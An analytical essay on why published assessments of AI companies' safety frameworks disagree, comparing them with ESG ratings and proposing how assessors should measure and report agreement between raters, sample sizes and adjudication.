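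Investors have had this problem for longer, because agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings. Krippendorff's alpha for the six agencies was 0.55, below the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

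Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into three parts:

- **Scope** is disagreement about what to include. For example, one agency counts lobbying and another doesn't.
- **Measurement** is disagreement about how to assess the same thing. One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
- **Weight** is disagreement about how much each thing matters.

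To separate them, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and gave each company a score in every category an agency covered. They then estimated the formula that best reproduced each agency's overall ratings from its category scores. These formulas let them work out how much two ratings would differ if the agencies had covered the same categories, or had given them the same weights.

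Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. Agencies that used the same weights would therefore still disagree almost as much. Part of the measurement disagreement came from a halo effect, which explained 15% of the variation in category scores.

The split between sources of disagreement depends on how broadly the researchers define a category. If they had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap between the agencies and attributed all the disagreement to scope. They repeated the analysis with categories from an accounting standards body and got similar results.

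### Which part of the AI disagreement can be assigned

Nobody can repeat this calculation for AI companies because only five appear in all three assessments. A formula with four dimension weights and a constant could reproduce almost any five grades exactly, so a good fit would not be evidence that the formula is right. The published scores can still rule out some explanations for individual disagreements.

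AI Lab Watch's category scores show where Google DeepMind's lead over Meta comes from:

| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Points added to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Preventing models from scheming | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
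| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |

Testing and research together provide 70% of Google DeepMind's lead on AI Lab Watch. SaferAI gives no credit for published research, and it scores promises to test models rather than the tests themselves. Weights can't explain the lead, because Google DeepMind is ahead in every category. Most of the disagreement is therefore about scope, as Stelling and colleagues argue. Part of it could be called measurement if a promise to test and an actual test are treated as two measures of the same thing, but either way AI Lab Watch was looking mostly at what companies had done.

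The exact size of the gap matters less. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), Stein-Perlman wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it in September 2025.

Scope is a much weaker explanation for the disagreement with the Future of Life Institute. If the institute's wider scope were the only reason it preferred Google DeepMind, the preference should have disappeared in the domain that covers frameworks. But Google DeepMind's lead shrank only from 0.98 to 0.83 grade points there, even though the reviewers in this domain worked from SaferAI's own dimensions and analysis.

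Different weights for the four dimensions can't explain the result either. Let *i*, *a*, *t* and *g* be the weights for identification, analysis, treatment and governance. With SaferAI's dimension scores,

Google DeepMind's lead over Meta = 7t − i − 6a − 4g

Google DeepMind's distance behind Anthropic = 4i + 14t + 38g

Under any weights, Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is at most 7t and its distance behind Anthropic is at least 14t, so it is at least twice as far behind Anthropic as it is ahead of Meta. The institute's reviewers put it only 0.20 behind Anthropic and 0.83 ahead of Meta. Letter grades may stretch some differences more than others, but the two patterns differ so much that the reviewers probably judged the frameworks themselves differently.

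In their comments, the reviewers valued Google DeepMind's addition of harmful manipulation and misalignment to the risks it covers, and its early-warning tests, which leave a safety margin. They criticised Meta for its narrow range of risks, its high trigger and its lack of a defined process for halting development. The reviewers seem to have cared more about whether the plan was good, and SaferAI more about whether the company had committed to it.

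The rest of the disagreement can't be traced to a particular cause. Reviewers may have given extra weight to one criterion within a dimension, or a good opinion of Google DeepMind's research may have influenced how they read its framework. Google DeepMind scored higher than Meta in all six domains, which could be due to a halo effect or to Google DeepMind being better in each one. The institute would need to collect a grade for each indicator to tell these explanations apart.

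### A framework grade without a framework

The institute says this domain "evaluates the companies' published safety frameworks". In the summer 2026 index, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- in it even though neither had a published framework. xAI, which had one, received a D, only one grade higher.

Reviewers gave the two companies some credit for their dedicated safety teams as well as for Chinese regulation. Companies without a framework also gained a little for signing safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed these as "generic and used only as a reference". Regulation can't fully explain the two companies' grades, because DeepSeek operates under the same Chinese rules, has no framework either and got an F.

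If a company gets credit for having a safety team, the domain measures something like "evidence that the company manages catastrophic risk", and a reader who takes a D- to mean a poor framework will be wrong. Giving that credit is reasonable, and may even make the grade a better predictor of the company's conduct. The institute could still avoid the confusion by recording "no framework" in this domain and counting the safety teams under governance.

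### Writing for the rubric

Once a company knows the criteria, it could raise its score substantially by writing SaferAI's suggested improvements or its competitors' best provisions into its framework, without changing how it tests or protects its models. Berg and colleagues describe the same temptation for executives whose pay depends on an ESG rating, who might "hit the target" but "miss the point".

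G42 placed third with SaferAI's help. G42 may have written its framework to fit the rubric, or SaferAI may have given it good advice, and only evidence of what G42 does in practice could show which.

Companies don't seem to be chasing high scores in general, though, since Zhu found that they often weakened or removed commitments. Conflicting assessments may also weaken the incentive to seek high scores. Berg and colleagues point out that ESG ratings make it hard to tell leaders from average companies, and a company that receives conflicting ratings has less reason to work towards any one of them.

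California can now fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A firm promise may therefore raise a company's legal risk as well as its score. That risk should discourage empty promises, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may".

Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting audit criteria against gaming. Keeping a rubric secret would do that, but companies couldn't see why they lost points or challenge a mistake. An assessor could instead publish every criterion but wait until the frameworks are out to choose which promises to investigate. Companies would then have a reason to keep all their promises, because they wouldn't know which ones the assessor would check.

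### Testing scores against other evidence

A little evidence suggests that SaferAI's scores reflect more than the wording of frameworks. Eight of its twelve companies also appear in the study by Wang and colleagues, which looked for evidence that companies had kept their promises to the White House. Both assessments rank Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI above NVIDIA and Cohere. If the two rankings were unrelated, the same two companies would take the bottom two places in both about one time in 28. But the top six are also the only ones of the eight in the Frontier Model Forum, and both studies depend on what companies choose to publish. The match may therefore show only that some companies document their work more thoroughly than others.

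Audits with access to internal information would be a stronger test. Without first seeing the published scores, auditors could record whether each practice a framework promises exists and works. With twelve companies, even a correlation of 0.5 between overall scores and audit results could easily be due to chance, so comparing individual criteria would be much more informative. If companies that scored 75% on monitoring their safeguards monitored them no better than companies that scored 25%, that criterion would need rewriting. The audits would also have to include some low-scoring companies, which may be the least willing to let auditors in.

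Serious incidents are too rare to be a practical test of whether higher-scoring companies are safer. Suppose six low-scoring companies each have a serious incident once every five years on average, and six high-scoring companies each have one every ten years. That would be a large difference in safety, but the two groups together would have only 1.8 incidents a year. Researchers would need about 68 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take about 38 years. Companies with more users will also tend to have more incidents, and honest companies will report more of them. It would be more useful to study each incident closely to see whether staff had followed the framework and whether it had anticipated the risk.

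Records of whether companies keep their commitments could provide evidence much sooner, because many promises are tied to a date or an event, such as publishing test results when a model is released. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment specify what evidence would show that the company has met it, and suggest that companies could report on their progress after six months. A useful record would separate promises that were kept, kept late or broken from those that outsiders can't check. Lateness needs its own category because of cases like xAI's Grok 4, which came out without a model card. By November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had one from xAI to assess, and found it much less detailed than those of the leading companies.

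A company that promises very little can keep every promise, so a company's record of keeping its promises only makes sense alongside a score for its framework. A company that keeps all five of its easy promises may be doing less for safety than one that keeps 30 of 40 difficult ones.

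## What should a published assessment report?

The Future of Life Institute has not published how far its seven reviewers disagreed, and SaferAI had no second scorer whose ratings could be compared with the first's. An assessor can avoid both gaps by following a fixed procedure and publishing about a page of extra detail.

### The order of work

An assessor should freeze the rubric and the documents, train the raters, have them score separately, calculate their agreement, settle the disagreements and then run the sensitivity checks.

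Freezing the rubric stops an assessor from adjusting a criterion after seeing which companies score poorly on it. It also keeps the first and last scores comparable. Wang and colleagues refined their criteria during scoring, so they may have given some early scores under different rules from later ones. The frozen file should include the weights, cut-offs and planned checks. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* adds questions to settle before a study starts, including whether the study is about reliability (can raters tell the frameworks apart?) or agreement (do they give the same scores?), and which wider group of raters the results should represent.

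Assessors need to save the exact files they score because companies sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most only fixed things like typos and links, but Meta's dropped the words "match or" from its framework's scope, so the framework no longer covered models that merely match the best existing ones. The new file was still labelled version 1.1, so two raters who downloaded that version a few months apart could have scored different texts. Zhu stores each file with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them.

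Training lets raters discuss what "moderate" means before they score any frameworks. Without it, they work this out while scoring the first few, and judge those by a different standard from the rest. The practice texts should come from outside the study, and a recent version of a framework in the study is too similar. When Anthropic updated its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, 56 of the 61 commitments Zhu traced didn't change, so raters who practised on one version would already have discussed most of the answers for the other.

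Raters then score without seeing each other's work, so that one person's misreading doesn't spread. They should also avoid sharing a source of suggestions. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three people separately coded which AI risks insurers cover. Language models helped them find sources and suggested coding rules that might apply. The people made the final decisions, but if all three saw similar suggestions, some of their agreement could have come from the models.

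It also helps if raters record their doubts. In *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013) asked three experts to mark any biopsy on the border between two diagnoses and to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. A framework rater could similarly record a second-choice score, which the assessor could use to recalculate the results.

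The assessor should calculate agreement before the raters discuss their scores, because discussion removes the disagreements that the calculation is supposed to measure. The assessor should then save both original sets of scores in a file that nobody edits.

Adjudication corrects oversights, but it can also push results in one direction. Leung and colleagues first discussed their disagreements as a group, then moved any code still in dispute towards the more cautious answer. Such a rule is easy to apply consistently, but it can change scores substantially. If Wang and colleagues had settled all 117 of their disagreements by giving no point, the average company would have scored about 12 percentage points lower than if they had given the point in half of them. Readers can see such effects only if the assessor publishes the scores from before and after adjudication.

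Zhu did this, and it changed a finding. Before the disputed codes were reread, companies that described their revisions in prose seemed to leave more of their changes unmentioned than companies that listed them (74% against 63%). A simple significance test gave a p-value of 0.041, below the usual threshold of 0.05. After the rereading, the figures were 70% and 61% and the p-value was 0.10, so Zhu reported that the difference was not established.

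The sensitivity checks come last because they need the final scores. The assessor should publish the results of every check on the frozen list, including any that weaken the headline finding.

### A reporting list from medicine

Medical researchers have had a 15-item checklist for such reporting since 2011, when Kottner and colleagues published the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS). The main publication had more than 1,500 citations by July 2025. Most items apply to safety frameworks with little change. The last four rows of the table go wholly or partly beyond GRRAS.

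| What to report | What this means for safety frameworks | In GRRAS? |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric and documents | Version and date of each, with saved copies | Partly |
| Raters | How many scored each item, how the assessor chose them, their training and experience | Yes |
| What raters could see | Company names, earlier scores, model suggestions, other documents | Yes |
| Independence | Whether raters discussed or saw each other's scores first | Yes |
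| Double-scored share | How many items, and how the assessor drew them | Yes |
| Overall agreement | Raw agreement, and a coefficient with its interval | Yes |
| Agreement by criterion | Matches and mismatches on each criterion | Partly |
| Adjudication | Who settled disagreements, by what rule, and the scores before and after | No |
| Sensitivity checks | The result of every planned check | No |
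| Conflicts of interest | Work for, advice to or money from the companies, and what the assessor did about it | No |

Oster and colleagues suggest also reporting how researchers established the correct diagnosis. Nobody can look up the correct score for a safety framework, so the adjudicated score takes its place. This is another reason to describe the adjudication. The assessment should also report missing scores. *Inter‐Rater Reliability in Pre‐Anaesthetic Airway Assessment*, a plan for a review of reliability studies, includes them among the points to judge, along with independence and timing. If raters skip the hardest items, their measured agreement will be too high.

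In *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), including Kottner, set out a plan to review the research for GRRAS-COSMIN, a successor to GRRAS. They want to clear up the persistent confusion between reliability and agreement, and to take account of newer advice, such as on sample size. But their review excludes data on the reliability of automated systems, so assessors who use language models as raters will probably still need separate guidance.

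A study can be fully reported and still be poor. *Smartphone-Based 3D Surface Imaging for Breast Anthropometry, Symmetry Assessment, and Volumetry* gave papers up to two points for each GRRAS item and warned that the scores describe only how completely the papers report their methods. An assessor could likewise report every detail of an assessment in which two badly trained raters rarely agreed.

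### How many scores to double-score

Suppose an assessor has 780 scores, as SaferAI did, and expects two raters to agree on about 85% of them. The Wilson interval, which Zhu uses for the silent-change rates, shows how precisely a sample of *n* scores would measure that agreement. With *p* for the share of matches, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

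For 200 double-scored items, this is

(0.8596 ± 0.0504) ÷ 1.0192 = 0.79 to 0.89

| Double-scored items | 95% interval around 85% agreement | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73% to 92% | 20 points |
| 100 | 77% to 91% | 14 points |
| 200 | 79% to 89% | 10 points |
| 400 | 81% to 88% | 7 points |

Halving the width of the interval for raw agreement takes about four times as many scores, so 200 is a reasonable compromise. The interval for kappa will be wider, roughly the width for raw agreement divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. If chance would produce 75% agreement, an interval 10 points wide for raw agreement becomes one about 0.40 wide for kappa.

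How the assessor draws the sample matters as much as its size, because scores from the same document tend to share the same problems. The simplest plan is to rescore three whole frameworks, which gives 195 pairs. If scores within a framework resemble each other only slightly (a ρ of 0.05), those pairs are equivalent to about 46 independent ones, and the interval is about 21 points wide. Drawing 17 criteria from each of the twelve frameworks gives 204 pairs, equivalent to about 113 independent ones, and narrows the interval to about 13 points. But the second rater then has to read all twelve documents instead of three, which for Stelling and colleagues meant more than 100 pages.

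The assessor may want to include extra cases of a difficult or important kind in the sample. Oster and colleagues deliberately included more biopsies with the two diagnoses that pathologists find hardest, and planned to adjust for this in the analysis. An assessor can adjust by weighting the agreement on each kind of item by its share of all scores. Suppose commitments to halt development and similar items make up 20% of all scores but half of the sample, and raters agree on 70% of them and 90% of the rest. Agreement in the sample is 80%, but the estimate for the whole assessment is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 90%, or 86%.

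A sample of this size gives little information about single criteria. The 204 pairs are spread over 65 criteria, or about three each. Even if two raters scored everything, each criterion would have only twelve pairs, and 10 matches out of 12 gives an interval from 55% to 95%. The match counts for each criterion are still worth publishing, since a criterion with 4 matches out of 12 probably needs rewriting, but firm comparisons should use whole dimensions.

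A small team that can't double-score everything can double-score a sample of each dimension, then score the rest twice wherever agreement between raters falls below a minimum set in advance. It can also double-score every item that could move a company across a pass mark. Two organisations could rescore samples of each other's work, so that some of the scores come from raters who didn't help write the rubric. If none of this is possible, the team can publish broad groups of companies instead of a ranking.

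### A model paragraph

All the numbers below are invented. They describe an assessment of twelve frameworks on 60 criteria, each met or unmet.

> Two raters applied version 1.2 of the rubric, frozen on 1 March, to framework files saved the same day. Rater A, a risk analyst, scored all 720 items. Rater B, a lawyer, scored 240 of them, drawn at random with 20 from each framework, without seeing A's scores. They agreed on 204 of the 240 (85%). Each found 72 items met, so neither was stricter overall. Kappa was 0.64 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.79, allowing for similar scores within a framework). Agreement was lowest on governance (47 of 60) and highest on risk identification (55 of 60). A third person settled the 36 disagreements and changed 14 of A's scores. At that rate, double-scoring the other 480 items would have changed about 28 more. Five frameworks reached the pass mark of 40%, which the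 team chose before scoring. Six would pass at 35% and three at 45%. Company F missed the pass mark by one criterion, so a different rater could easily have passed it. None of the three people has worked for or advised any of the companies.

The paragraph is about 190 words long, and readers can check much of it. For example, each rater found 30% of the items met, which puts chance agreement at 0.58 and kappa at 0.64. Company F can also see that its fail is doubtful, which it could not learn from a list of results alone. The full scores and the results for each criterion can go in an online file.

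### What five assessments disclose

The next table compares SaferAI's assessment by Stelling and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, the 2025 transparency index by Wan and colleagues, the White House study by Wang and colleagues, and Zhu's *Silent Revision*. It has no totals because each total would itself be a score from one rater, which would need checking.

| Item | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute | Transparency index | White House study | *Silent Revision* |
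|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version or cut-off date of the evidence | Partly: names Anthropic's version, rescored companies that revised | Yes: 3 June 2026 | Partly: models as of May 2025, but companies could update disclosures later | Yes: 31 December 2024 | Yes: saved files with hashes |
| Rubric fixed before scoring | Partly: says the method stays fixed, gives no date | Partly: fixed indicators, but reviewers chose the weights | Partly: indicators ready by April, some scoring rules standardised later | No: criteria developed during scoring | Partly: final codebook followed the first pass |
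| Number of raters per score | Yes: one, then two reviewers | No: seven in all, no count per domain | Yes: two | Yes: two | Yes: one person, plus models |
| Who the raters were | Partly: names the team, not who scored what | Yes: names and biographies | Partly: "team members" | Partly: two of the authors | Yes: the author and named models |
| Separate scores from two people | No: colleagues reviewed the first scores | Partly: several reviewers, no word on whether they conferred | Yes: all 1,300 | Yes: all 480 | No: only models coded separately |
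| Agreement before discussion | No | No | Yes: raw agreement | Yes: raw agreement | Yes: between models and with the author's codes |
| Coefficient with an interval | No | No | No | No | Yes: Krippendorff's alpha |
| Agreement by criterion | No | No | No: one overall figure | No: one overall figure | Partly: separate figures for three coding decisions |
| Scores before adjudication | No: final scores only | No: averages only | Partly: average change after companies replied | No: final scores only | Yes: codes from every stage |
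| Reasons for scores | Yes: quotation and reason for all 780 | Partly: selected comments | Yes: justification for each indicator | Yes: reason and source for all 480 | Yes: passages and notes |
| Ties to companies | Partly: helped write G42's framework, doesn't say who did | Partly: says it chose reviewers without conflicts | Yes: one author's move to Google, with dates | No: none mentioned with the scoring | Partly: names the Anthropic models it used |

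The two projects that had two people score every item, by Wan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, each report agreement only as a single percentage. They could probably add most of the missing statistics without any new scoring, since a kappa, its interval and a count for each indicator need only the two original sets of scores. Zhu reports the most, but had no second scorer to compare with.

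Agreement between raters can't be calculated unless someone keeps each rater's scores. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) describe how a panel at a global bank rated ten platforms for building AI agents from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. The bank's laboratory kept the averages but not each rater's scores, so Ali and colleagues couldn't calculate inter-rater reliability. They call keeping the scores "a required improvement".

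Eight of the nine dimensions had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the total. Ali and colleagues suspect a halo effect from the vendors' demonstrations, though some platforms may also have been better at everything. Individual scores would also have helped to distinguish between these explanations, because a halo effect is likely to be stronger in some raters than in others.

The number of raters is also unclear. The averages for one platform, Glean, are all multiples of one third, and those for another, CrewAI, are all multiples of one tenth. This suggests that each average is based on about three scores for Glean and ten for CrewAI. If so, Glean's averages are roughly 1.8 times as uncertain, yet the two platforms are adjacent in the ranking, with totals of 43.0 and 41.6.

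### Cost, confidentiality and false precision

The obvious objection is that a more thorough assessment takes longer. The 2025 transparency index took a year, partly because of long exchanges with companies. A slow assessment of safety frameworks can be out of date before it is published, and a non-profit may reasonably prefer to assess twelve companies once rather than six twice.

A second set of scores doesn't have to take long. At ten minutes each, which is only a guess, 204 scores would take 34 hours, or about a week of one person's time, plus the reading. Some teams have already done the time-consuming part. Leung and colleagues had three people code all 1,430 combinations of 55 threats and 26 insurance products, but the section of their paper headed "Coding process and inter-rater reliability" gives no figure for agreement. If they kept the codes, they could calculate one in an afternoon.

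Confidentiality is a more serious difficulty for expert panels, since it helps reviewers to be frank. Removing names from individual grades may not protect it. If three people graded a domain and the Future of Life Institute published the average, highest and lowest grades, anyone could work out the remaining grade. A reviewer who knew their own grade could then narrow down who gave the others.

Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold individual grades, but not to withhold every measure of disagreement. The institute could publish one alpha for each domain, calculated across all nine companies, which would show whether the reviewers broadly agreed without revealing any single grade. It could also state how many reviewers graded each domain. If even that seemed too revealing, an outside statistician could do the calculations under a confidentiality agreement.

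The last objection is that coefficients add false precision. An alpha of 0.71, published alone, can make loose judgements look scientific, and some readers will take it as an endorsement. But a score of 34% or a grade average of 2.28 already looks precise, and an interval or a count of disagreements shows readers how much of that precision to ignore. Readers are also less likely to mistake a plain count, such as "36 disagreements in 240", for an endorsement. An assessor without the time or people for a second set of scores can still publish a written critique of each framework, with quotations and reasons but no numbers.
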